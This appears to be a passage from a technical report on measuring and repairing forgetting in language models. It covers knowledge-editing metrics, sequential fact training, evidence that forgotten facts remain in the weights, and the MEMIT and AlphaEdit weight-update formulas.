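MEMIT would be the best editor for Qwen-2.5 and AlphaEdit the worst if they were judged by consistency alone, but MEMIT's retention was 0.059 and AlphaEdit's was 0.885. This can happen because, by definition, a model that learns five facts out of a hundred and keeps all five has perfect consistency.

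MEMIT's score is still puzzling. Gu and colleagues attribute it to predictions that never change, but their formula doesn't count answers that stay wrong. It is also hard to see how 98.6% of right answers could stay right after each set of ten edits when the half-life in the same run was five edits. The published scores may not have been calculated with the published formula.

Half-life has a similar weakness because it is relative to the starting level. On Llama-3 8B, WISE had a longer half-life than AlphaEdit (52 edits versus 39), but it got the newest fact right in only one of the 50 tests, while AlphaEdit got it right in 28.

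After editing with AlphaEdit, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered about 98% of the original questions but only about 5% of the reworded ones, although a typical rewording was as slight as "What is Benjamin White's age?" A forgetting curve based on the original questions would show almost no loss over 500 edits, even though the model had mostly retained a link between one string of words and one number. A generalisation score near zero doesn't show retention by itself either, since WISE scored −0.003 by getting almost everything wrong in both wordings.

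Fluency scores detect a different failure. After many edits, some models answered with rows of commas or fragments of code, and MEMIT's fluency score on Qwen-2.5 was 0.054. The measure is crude because a response that repeated one English word indefinitely would get the maximum score.

#### The old end of the curve

The right-hand end of a forgetting curve is based on very little data. The score at age 0 comes from fifty test results, but the score at age 499 comes from only one, the result for the first fact at the last test. Every fact aged 400 or more comes from the first 100 edits, which the editor made before most of the damage to the model occurred. A curve can therefore rise with age even if no fact becomes easier to recall.

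Gu and colleagues report such rises on the scenario questions and cite negative decay as evidence. But decay averages the differences between neighbouring points, so everything cancels except the two ends:

decay = [F(0) − F(499)] / 499

AlphaEdit's decay on Qwen-2.5 was −0.00008. After rounding, the formula gives this value when edit success is 0.96 and the model answers the question about the first fact correctly at the last test, so the sign of the score depended on that single multiple-choice question.

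Guessing also makes the scenario results harder to interpret. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about a quarter of them right. WISE's retention on Llama-3.1 was 0.031 on the concept questions and 0.258 on the scenario questions, and the second figure is about what guessing would produce. Its half-life on the scenario questions was 311 edits, but half of its initial accuracy of 0.30 is 0.15, which guessing alone would normally exceed.

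Guessing cannot explain all the improvement, since UltraEdit's retention on Llama-3 8B rose from 0.032 to 0.557. Gu and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model several ways to reach an answer. A simpler explanation may be that the original model could already answer some of these questions by picking the most plausible option. Testing it before the first edit would show whether it could.

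### How the test asks the question

Older tests of knowledge editing often made the task much easier than it would be in use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, trace most of the inflation in scores to two practices. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts each next word. If the right answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies "Horacio" even when the model would have written another name, then checks whether the model predicts "Coppola". The second is cutting off the response at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors that follow.

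Yang and colleagues used six editors to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, making each edit separately on the original model. When the model had to write its own answers and decide where to stop, average success was 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% typical of earlier tests. For an editor called GRACE, success fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then contradicted or garbled it. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success across the editors they tested was about 10%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as one of its core tests. A forgetting curve measured with teacher forcing could stay high long after the model could no longer give the answer unaided.

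Another problem is that tests of facts an edit should leave unchanged usually compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset, which the original model may never have known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a dataset widely used for such tests. Its answers agreed with the reference in about 33% of cases, and only 0.5% of those answers matched the reference wording exactly. A more lenient score, based on individual tokens with teacher forcing, was 40.6% for facts the model knew and 37.6% for facts it did not, so it barely distinguished known facts from unknown ones.

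Some researchers recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, for instance with KL divergence, using the original model as the reference. This detects changes too small to alter an answer. However, KL divergence also counts harmless shifts between correct answers, so it works best alongside a test of whether the answers are still right.

### Changes in individual answers

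An accuracy score can stay the same while the model loses some facts and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. They count questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting and those that go from wrong to right as backward transfer. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before an update and 70 after it, it may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15.

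On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, it should guess correctly once for every three wrong guesses. A model that gets 20% of the questions wrong has therefore guessed another 6.7% correctly and knows the remaining 73.3%, which is also the most it could forget.

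For a lucky answer to look like forgetting, the model must guess right before the update and wrong after it. The expected share is

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example, the correction is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%. If the model lost ten answers and gained none, corrected forgetting is 8% by the paper's formula, although the paper gives about 6%. The correction for answers gained has the same value, so the two cancel in the net change.

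The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A model that is guessing may instead pick the same wrong option every time, and then the formula subtracts too much. The formula also cannot distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the prompt fails to bring out. When Harmon and colleagues gave coding models a chat-style prompt, the models often buried their answers in code and forgetting appeared large, but it appeared much smaller when the prompt included worked examples.

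Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. After instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to follow requests, a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost 8.2% of its answers and gained 11.0%, so its average accuracy rose despite the losses. Continued pretraining on code also caused both losses (7.6%) and gains (6.2%). In general, forgetting was low to moderate and tended to be lower in larger models.

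The losses were also uneven. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of its answers on two tasks about sports and films, but its mathematics improved. Intellect-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, was at the other extreme, losing 1.3% and gaining 1.4% compared with the model it came from. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training hardly changed the model. Some of Intellect-2's gains and losses may be noise, because it sampled its answers at random and could give a different one each time.

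### Following a single exposure

Scoring answers as right or wrong is too coarse to show the effect of training on one document once, but the effect is detectable on average in the model's log-probabilities. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how long it lasts in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The institute had published a late stage of the model's training, with 50 billion tokens in a known order. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. To select these, they assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and picked one document from each pair at random. The published run served as a control because its data and their order were otherwise the same.

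For each document, they took the average log-probability per token in their own model and subtracted the average in the control model. They then subtracted the same difference for its partner, a document neither model had trained on. This second step was essential because training on arXiv papers also raised the log-probability of arXiv papers their model had never seen, by 0.0421 per token. Inclusion in the training data added only another 0.0232.

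For the main set of 4,832 pairs, one exposure added an average of 0.0221 by the end of training, making each token about 2.2% more likely. The included document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. Results for individual documents varied too much to show reliably which ones the model had read.

The final model seemed to show no forgetting, because documents from early in the run had about as strong an effect as documents from near the end. Saved copies of the model from every 1,000 training steps showed otherwise:

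| Training steps since the exposure | Share of the peak effect remaining |
|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% |

These shares are upper limits because the first saved copy after an exposure came 495 steps late on average, when some of the effect had probably already gone. Each step is a single gradient step on about two million tokens, so the figures cannot be converted into numbers of update rounds.

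Measuring only the final model was misleading because the learning rate fell to zero during the run. Documents from the first 4,000 steps had a peak effect of 0.0843, of which 21% survived, while documents from after step 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.0217, of which 82% survived. Both groups therefore ended with an effect of about 0.018, although the early documents had lost much more of theirs. A developer who compares old and new facts only at the end of a run could misjudge forgetting in the same way whenever the model learned the old facts under different conditions.

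Log-probability can fall without a loss of ability. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting by both loss on general text and benchmark scores, because either can change without the other. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* adds samples of the model's own writing and a comparison of its internal states. For facts added by an update, log-probabilities are most useful as a supplement, since they can reveal traces of a fact the model no longer gives as its answer.

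### Comparing two update schedules

Forgetting curves from different schedules are not directly comparable if their horizontal axis is memory age, counted in update rounds. In the earlier twelve-day stream, for example, if each daily round destroys 4% of the facts learned so far and each four-day round destroys 10%, the daily schedule has the flatter curve. But by day 12 the first fact has a 64% chance of having survived eleven daily rounds (0.96¹¹), compared with 81% for two four-day rounds (0.9²). Comparing the schedules therefore requires shared test dates, such as days 4, 8 and 12, and a second set of curves plotted against the time since each fact arrived.

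Testing on the days between updates also captures errors caused by waiting to update. On day 7 of the four-day schedule, the model has not yet been trained on the facts from days 5 to 7. These facts count as wrong in a score of what the model can answer, but they should be excluded from a score of what it has forgotten.

A fair comparison needs at least the following:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
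| Starting point | Run every test below on the original model, including the questions about facts it has yet to learn |
| Learning | Test each fact just after its round, and compare the result with a model trained on all the facts together |
| Retention of added facts | Test every fact so far on the shared dates, with original and reworded questions and answers the model writes itself |
| Original knowledge | Count answers lost and gained on a fixed set of questions, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice ones |
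| Unrelated abilities | Use benchmarks for skills the new material does not teach, such as reasoning, mathematics and following instructions |
| Fluency | Score the share of readable text, and read a sample of the responses |

ForgetBench covers much of the second and third rows, and fluency, but it has no test of unrelated abilities.

The comparison also needs enough facts and several runs with the facts in different orders. ForgetBench measures edit success on 50 facts per run. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about seven points for one schedule and ten for the difference between two, so a ten-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

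## What survives when facts are trained in one at a time

After learning about Zorvathine, Qwen3 learned nineteen more invented facts, and by the end it had lost most of the earlier ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, 2026), a single-author version of the study described earlier, reports this experiment. The four-billion-weight model trained on one fact per round for 192 gradient steps, using a new LoRA adapter that O'Neill then merged into the weights. After the twentieth round, O'Neill tested the model again on facts 1 to 19. Each method had three runs.

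O'Neill marked the answers both leniently and strictly. Suppose the question is how to liquefy a solid sample of Zorvathine, and the model states that Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The lenient marking described earlier accepts this, but strict marking requires the answer itself, which is to cool the sample. If a model scores much higher under lenient marking, it can reproduce facts that it often fails to apply.

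Two of the methods used ordinary fine-tuning on different data. One repeated the fact's sentence in two simple framings. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, worked implications and contrasts with what the model would otherwise assume. When O'Neill tested facts straight after training, repetition scored 11 to 13 points higher on recall and reworded questions. Varied examples scored higher on questions that combined the fact with other knowledge (60% against 40%).

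The remaining methods used distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher here was a model with the fact in its prompt, and the student had to match it without seeing the fact. They could train on text written by the teacher or by the student. These are the strict scores after twenty rounds, leaving out questions that asked the model to choose between the new fact and its usual assumption:

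| Training used for every fact | Accuracy on facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 14% |
| Distillation on the student's text | 27–32% |

The model did learn from the repeated statements, since it got 65% of the questions right before any later facts arrived. But the training badly damaged the model. The original model scored about 80% on a set of general tests, while the models trained on repeated statements finished with 3% to 37%. Cutting the training to 24 steps per fact left the general score at 54%, yet retention was still only 6%. The distilled models also deteriorated, with 35% to 46% of their outputs falling into loops by the twentieth round.

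A second set of facts gave similar results, with retention of 31–49% for varied examples and 1–7% for repeated statements. Most of the loss came early. With repeated statements, accuracy on earlier facts had fallen to 2% by the fifth round.

This second experiment also compared facts that contradicted the model's assumptions with facts that did not. O'Neill had predicted that the model would forget the contradictory facts faster, but they survived better by 12.3 points. The two groups had different questions, and one statistical test gave a p-value of 0.064, so the difference may not be real. The result still weakens the earlier argument, based on the penguin experiments, that facts like Zorvathine exaggerate forgetting.

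Over a hundred rounds, retention with varied examples fell to 25–28% and levelled off. Losses can be heavier when each round contains many facts. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* describes 100 rounds of fine-tuning, each on 50 or 100 question–answer pairs. At the end, the model correctly answered an average of 1.2% of the questions it had trained on. Accuracy on a typical group of questions fell by more than half within one or two rounds.

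### The effect of later training data

In the twenty-round runs, the same method trained both the earlier and the later facts. Varied examples might have made each fact more durable, or they might have made each new fact less harmful to the old ones. O'Neill separated these explanations by training 24 facts with either method, then training ten further facts with either method. Only questions that the model got right just after learning the first facts by both methods counted. The table gives the share it still got right at the end:

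| How the model learned the earlier fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later facts' training data from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention of the earlier fact by an average of 37.6 points, with a 95% interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Making the same change to the earlier fact's data changed retention by −2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. So a fact learned from varied examples is easier to use, but the model apparently forgets it as readily as one learned from repeated statements. Varied examples probably did better in the twenty-round runs because the later rounds did less damage.

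Some of that damage was general. Even with the relevant fact in its prompt, the model scored 45.5 points lower on questions after ten later rounds of repeated statements than after ten rounds of varied examples. Excluding questions on which any of the models had fallen into repetition reduced the effect only slightly, to 36.8 points. But a model can lose much of its ability to answer questions without producing obvious nonsense, so the experiment does not show that the later facts selectively removed the earlier ones.

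Training for 192 steps on one sentence may also change the model more than training for 192 steps on 24 examples, and how far the outputs move partly predicts forgetting. The forgetting could therefore be caused by the narrowness of the data or by the larger change it produces. Comparing the two kinds of data with updates of equal size would help to distinguish these causes.

Another of O'Neill's experiments suggests that the data are only part of the explanation. O'Neill added a penalty for changing the model's outputs from what they were before each round. With the same repeated statements, retention rose from 1% to 36%, and the drop in general test scores shrank from 66 points to 5. However, the model learned less well, with 49% accuracy on each fact just after training. It also still ended up far from the original, as measured by KL divergence on unrelated text, so total distance doesn't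 fully explain the damage either.

### Keeping updates out of each other's way

If new updates cause the damage, changing their direction might reduce it. O'Neill calculated the gradient of the loss on earlier facts and removed from each LoRA update the part that would raise that loss. Any update that would have raised the loss became orthogonal to the gradient, so to first order it should have left the loss unchanged. Retention improved by only 1.4 points, with an interval of −2.1 to 5.0, and removing a random direction worked about as well. The test followed only five earlier facts, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

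The predicted harm from one update correlated fairly well with its immediate effect (0.795), but negatively with forgetting at the end of the sequence (−0.258). Su and Zhang had the same difficulty forecasting forgetting from local measurements.

A related method, O-LoRA, discourages each new LoRA addition from using directions that earlier additions used. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tested it over 100 rounds, in combination with other protective methods. Compared with simply merging each addition, O-LoRA slightly improved retention on two sets of natural-language questions but reduced it on a set of random symbol pairs. It preserved general abilities much better on the natural-language sets. Keeping updates apart in the weights may therefore help, but it doesn't ensure that the model can still answer questions about earlier facts.

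### Whether forgotten facts are still in the weights

A model may fail a question because training has erased the fact, or because the question no longer brings out a fact that is still there. If the second explanation is right, retention scores overstate how much knowledge has been lost. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made an early version of this argument in 2024. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) summarises it as follows: fine-tuning shifts the model's implicit inference about what task a prompt calls for towards the fine-tuning data, which suppresses older abilities that a different prompt can still recover.

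O'Neill looked for traces of forgotten facts in the log-probability of each fact's original sentence. Training on the sentence raises this, and later rounds lower it again. The share of the increase that survives is

(log-probability now − before training) / (just after training − before training)

For facts where the model failed every question, the median was 69% with repeated statements and 79% with varied examples. Sentences the model had never trained on also became more likely during the runs. Correcting for this reduced the medians to 57% and 67%. None of the forgotten facts came close to its original level.

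This is good evidence that the weights keep some trace of the training sentence, but the percentages may overstate how useful that trace is. Suppose a sentence's log-probability rises from −30 to −2 during training and later falls to −10.7. The sentence has kept 69% of the increase and is still vastly more likely than it was before training, but it is about 6,000 times less likely than it was just after training. As with teacher forcing, the calculation supplies the correct earlier words at every step, so it cannot show whether the model would produce the fact when asked a question.

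O'Neill also found that when the model was trained on repeated statements, 225 of its 327 wrong answers about forgotten facts contained material from a later fact. When it was trained on varied examples, the share was 1%, although the model had completely forgotten only three facts in those runs. O'Neill interprets this to mean that questions about an old fact had begun to lead the model to a newer one.

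A simpler possible explanation for the intrusions is that the model overapplies the fact it learned last. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, found that learning a new fact can cause a model to apply it where it doesn't belong. In one of O'Neill's own tests, a model that had just trained on a single repeated statement recited it in reply to every question, even when the prompt contained the facts it needed. A model in that state would answer questions about old facts with the newest one, whether or not it still retained the old ones. Other kinds of fine-tuning can produce different failures. *Knowing but Not Saying* reports that most recall failures there were problems of format or wordiness, with few clear substitutions of one name for another.

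O'Neill retrained one forgotten fact, and it took the entire allowance of training steps, while a new fact took eight. O'Neill suggests that relearning was slow because it had to displace the newer facts. Slow relearning is the opposite of what one would normally expect if the forgotten fact were still stored intact, but one example can't settle whether it was.

Stating a forgotten fact in the prompt raised accuracy to 77% in the runs with varied examples. This shows that the model could still use the fact when given the text. It doesn't show whether the model still stored the fact, because a model that had never learned it could do the same.

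#### Recovering facts without showing them again

A better way to test whether a model still stores old facts is to try to revive them without giving it any information about them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

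Zheng and colleagues then trained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out questions was close to 100% for a copy saved early in the new training, and 96% for one saved at the end. The biographies were random, so learning one person's birthday could not reveal another's. Most of the facts must therefore still have been in the weights, but the model had lost the ability to produce them in answer to a question.

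The result may not carry over to facts from short update rounds, because long training may store facts in a form that is much harder to erase. The model in this experiment learned the biographies over 80,000 steps of pretraining, then trained for another 62,500 steps on answering questions about them. O'Neill's facts had 192 steps of training each.

Changing the prompt can also revive old abilities. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes restoring performance on earlier tasks by supplying a correct line of reasoning or by altering the prompt, for instance with text unrelated to the task. Recovery with unrelated text is stronger evidence that the abilities survived, because a correct line of reasoning may reveal most of the answer.

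Other researchers have recovered facts by changing the weights directly. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* tests whether the common shift in internal states described earlier hides old facts. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked old facts the model had already known. They then subtracted the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The subtraction used no information about the old facts, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

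The kind of new facts determined whether ordinary training would have undone the shift. The model recovered some of the old facts as training continued if the new ones were about invented people with randomly assigned details. With facts about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new one. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shift still helped the model with the new facts, and training therefore didn't reverse it.

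These results come from one small pretrained model. Subtracting the strongest direction also removed some of the new knowledge, and it did not stop the slower loss of individual facts. A developer could therefore face both problems at once, with some facts temporarily inaccessible and others gradually disappearing.

#### Facts overwritten by editing

Knowledge editing is meant to replace an old answer, so it is a direct test of whether overwriting erases anything. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied MEMIT and an earlier editor, ROME, which changes a single weight matrix. A typical edit would make a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The researchers looked for a set of weights in the edited layer that they could set to zero to undo many different edits.

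They trained one such mask for each combination of model and editor. For ROME, they used 3,000 edits and tested the mask on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they trained it on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on 1,000 different ones. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. Before masking, the models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases. These are the results on the edits that the masks had not trained on:

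| Model | Editor | Weights removed from the edited layer | Original answer more likely than the new one | Top prediction same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

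Each mask worked on facts it had not been trained on, so it cannot simply have stored the original answers. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old knowledge. In the two models they analysed, an edit wrote an unusually strong signal into the edited layer, and later attention layers gave that signal too much weight. The mask removed most of this excess attention. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits cut their success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on the same mechanism.

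The experiment tested facts from original training after one round of editing. ROME made each edit on its own, and MEMIT made all its edits in one batch. Neither test shows whether a mask could recover an early edit after hundreds of later ones. Both editors also leave most of the network unchanged, so the original fact's survival somewhere in it is less surprising than it would be after twenty rounds of fine-tuning.

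### Repairing lost access

The amount of old material a developer needs to repair a model depends on whether facts are erased or inaccessible. If training has erased the facts individually, the developer has to teach each one again, but if many have become inaccessible together, training on a few of them may bring back the rest. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with safety training. Training on ten harmful examples reduced a Llama 2 chat model's score on a safety test from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals raised it again to about 99%.

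A developer can find out which case applies by repeating the biography test, retraining a copy of the model on half of the forgotten facts and testing it on the other half. The two halves must be independent, or the model may infer some answers from what it has just relearned. The original model should go through the same retraining as a control.

O'Neill's attempt at repair in the hundred-round runs was less successful. Every twenty rounds, O'Neill distilled all the facts so far into a fresh copy of the original model. Five rounds after the first repair, retention was 41%, compared with 38% without it. By round 100, retention was 25% with the repairs and 28% without. The repairs did help general abilities, which finished 12 points higher. O'Neill could not explain why retraining on every fact did not make more of them accessible.

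Preventing the damage worked better. In a separate set of runs, O'Neill compared two teachers for distillation: a frozen copy of the original model and the student's own latest version. With the frozen teacher, the model retained 54% of earlier facts after twenty rounds and lost no general ability. With the changing teacher, it retained 21% and lost 31 points on the general tests. About 13 points of the 33-point difference in retention depend on counting answers that ran past the length limit as wrong.

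Letting a model reason before it answers might recover more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but could not recall directly. Those facts came from the models' original training. The same test on facts from earlier update rounds would show whether reasoning can recover them too.

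Training a model to answer one question about a fact again may not enable it to use the fact in other questions. Even before any later training, O'Neill's models could state a fact on request only 34% of the time, although they could answer many questions about it. When a question required two facts, they answered correctly 32% of the time from the weights, compared with 91% when both facts were in the prompt. A repair therefore needs testing with several kinds of question, including ones that combine facts.

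When the aim is to delete old facts, their survival is a problem. An edit that replaces someone's private address may stop the model from giving the old address in ordinary use but still let anyone who can change the weights recover it.

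## Editing facts in groups or one by one

In the two-weight example, writing two facts one after the other almost erased the first, although the row could store both. Knowledge editing is a good setting for studying this loss because an editor calculates its weight changes from a formula. Researchers can therefore work out how grouping facts affects the result, and whether an editor that receives facts one at a time can reach the same weights as one that has them all at the start.

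### How an editor writes a fact

Every layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network made of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. Locate-then-edit methods treat the second matrix as a key-value store. The vector that enters this matrix is the key, and the vector that comes out is the value, which the layer adds to the model's internal state.

Suppose the new fact concerns the prompt "The president of the United States is". The editor runs the prompt and records the key at the last word of the subject, "States". It then uses gradient descent, without changing the weights, to search for a value that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value while other keys still produce their old ones. Editors usually do this in a few early layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B.

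Let the columns of K be the new keys and the columns of V the values they should produce. K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values of ordinary text, and W₀ is the original matrix. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write it, MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the squared error on the new facts, and the second is the squared change in the outputs for ordinary text. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

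Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

R is V − W₀K, the error on each new fact before the edit. The formula in the two-fact example is the special case with a single fact, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ = 0.1I, which penalizes change equally in every direction.

The editor needs only K₀K₀ᵀ for this, not the original training data. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

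MEMIT penalizes changes to the outputs for ordinary text but still allows some damage if a new fact requires it. AlphaEdit is stricter and allows only weight changes perpendicular to the keys of ordinary text, which leave those outputs as they were. If the two-weight model had learned fact one in its original training, its row would have started at (1, 0). Fact one's key is also (1, 0), so AlphaEdit could change only the second weight. Setting that weight to −2 would give fact two its target of −1 and leave fact one at exactly 1. In a real model, ordinary text probably produces keys that point at least slightly in every direction, so the protection has to be approximate.

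Both protections apply to what the model learned in its original training. If a developer reruns MEMIT for each new fact, the formula has no term for the facts from earlier rounds. When AlphaEdit is used for a series of edits, it adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix it inverts, which also penalizes changes to their outputs.

### Solving for both facts

Solving the two-fact example jointly puts both keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), in K and their targets, 1 and −1, in V. Then RKᵀ is (0.4, −0.8), and the matrix to invert has the rows (1.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74). The solution is W = (0.8, −1.6), which returns 0.8 for fact one and −0.8 for fact two. Both readings are 0.2 short of their targets because of the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

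Liu and colleagues show that an editor can reach the same weights one fact at a time. With λ₁ = 1, their recursive rule for a new fact with key k is

new Δ = old Δ + (r − old Δ · k) kᵀA⁻¹

A is λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over all facts so far, including the new one. The error r is measured from the original weights. Earlier edits have already moved the output for this key by old Δ · k, so the current error is r − old Δ · k.

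For fact two, r is −1 and the current error is −1.545, the same as when the facts were written one by one without protection. But including fact one's key in A shifts the weight change per unit of error from (0.545, 0.727) to (0.071, 1.035). Nearly all of the change is now in the second weight, which has no effect on fact one. The first weight falls only from 0.909 to 0.8, and the result is the joint solution.

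The appendices to the paper also set out a rule that lies between these two. It includes the past keys in A but leaves out the subtraction, so it adds r kᵀA⁻¹. These are the results of the different rules after both facts:

| Rule | W | Fact one (target 1) | Fact two (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, ignoring past keys | (0.066, −1.124) | 0.066 | −0.860 |
| One by one, protecting past keys, without the subtraction | (0.839, −1.035) | 0.839 | −0.325 |
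| One by one, recursive rule | (0.8, −1.6) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Both facts together | (0.8, −1.6) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Protecting past keys preserves fact one. But without the subtraction, the editor corrects an error of −1 when the real error is −1.545, so it writes fact two poorly.

The subtraction is needed only because r comes from the original weights. If an editor measured r from the current weights, r would already include the subtraction, and the rule that protects past keys would be identical to the recursive rule. The source of the errors therefore matters, but the paper is not entirely consistent about it. The derivation uses the original weights throughout. But Liu and colleagues attribute the explosive weight growth of failing editors to keys and errors that can grow with the edited weights, which could not happen if both came from the original model. Some of the advantage they found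 for the recursive rule may come from calculating keys and values on an undamaged model.

Jiang and colleagues tested part of this idea in their editor, NSE, which always finds its target values with the original weights. When they used the edited weights instead, Llama 3 8B's score for preserving neighbouring facts fell from 87.7% to 76.6%, although the share of successful edits rose slightly, from 96.1% to 98.9%.

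### How fast the weights grow

A model with one weight shows why the rules behave differently over a long series of edits. Suppose the key is always 1, λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ is 1, and every edit has an error of 1 measured from the original weights. A rule that ignores earlier edits adds 1/2 each time. A rule that protects past keys adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, because each edit makes A larger. Under the recursive rule, the total change after t edits is t/(t + 1). After 10,000 edits, the weight has moved by 5,000 under the first rule, by about 8.8 under the second and by just under 1 under the third.

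Liu and colleagues prove that these growth rates are general upper limits. The size of the weight matrix grows at most linearly when the editor ignores history and at most logarithmically when it protects past keys, and it stays below a constant under the recursive rule.

The proofs require the keys and errors to stay below a fixed size. They also assume that the keys of the edits cover every direction reasonably well. The one-weight example further assumes that the editor never remeasures the error. If it did so before each edit, there would soon be nothing left to correct, even if the editor ignored history. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries, so the 10,000 edits in the experiments could not have covered every direction. The limits are therefore better read as an explanation of the pattern than as a guarantee for those runs.

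The measured weights followed the predicted order. Editors that did not account for earlier edits deteriorated within a few hundred edits, and trimming each change after calculating it delayed this by only a few hundred more. Editors that protected past keys lasted for thousands of edits. MEMIT with this protection broke down at around 6,000 edits, when the weights suddenly grew, the edits failed, and the model failed a test of general language ability.

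The recursive rule kept growth modest but did not stop it. In Qwen3-8B, the size of the matrix in layer 4 rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, while the matrices in the other four edited layers grew by 4% to 12%. A constant upper limit on matrix size is a poor measure of how much of the model's knowledge survives.

### Ten thousand edits

The main experiments made 10,000 edits, one per round. They used ZsRE and CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true statements with false ones, for example by making English the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with MEMIT's objective and the batch-equivalent rule, as percentages:

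| Test | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts, original wording | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Edited facts, reworded | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality (unrelated facts) | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

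Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 91.3% because more facts had to share the same matrices. Solving for all 10,000 facts together also gave 91.3%, and no choice of order or group size would avoid the decline under this objective. The early facts did lose some retention, in the sense used in this report, as their memory age increased, but they would have lost as much if all the facts had been added at the same time.

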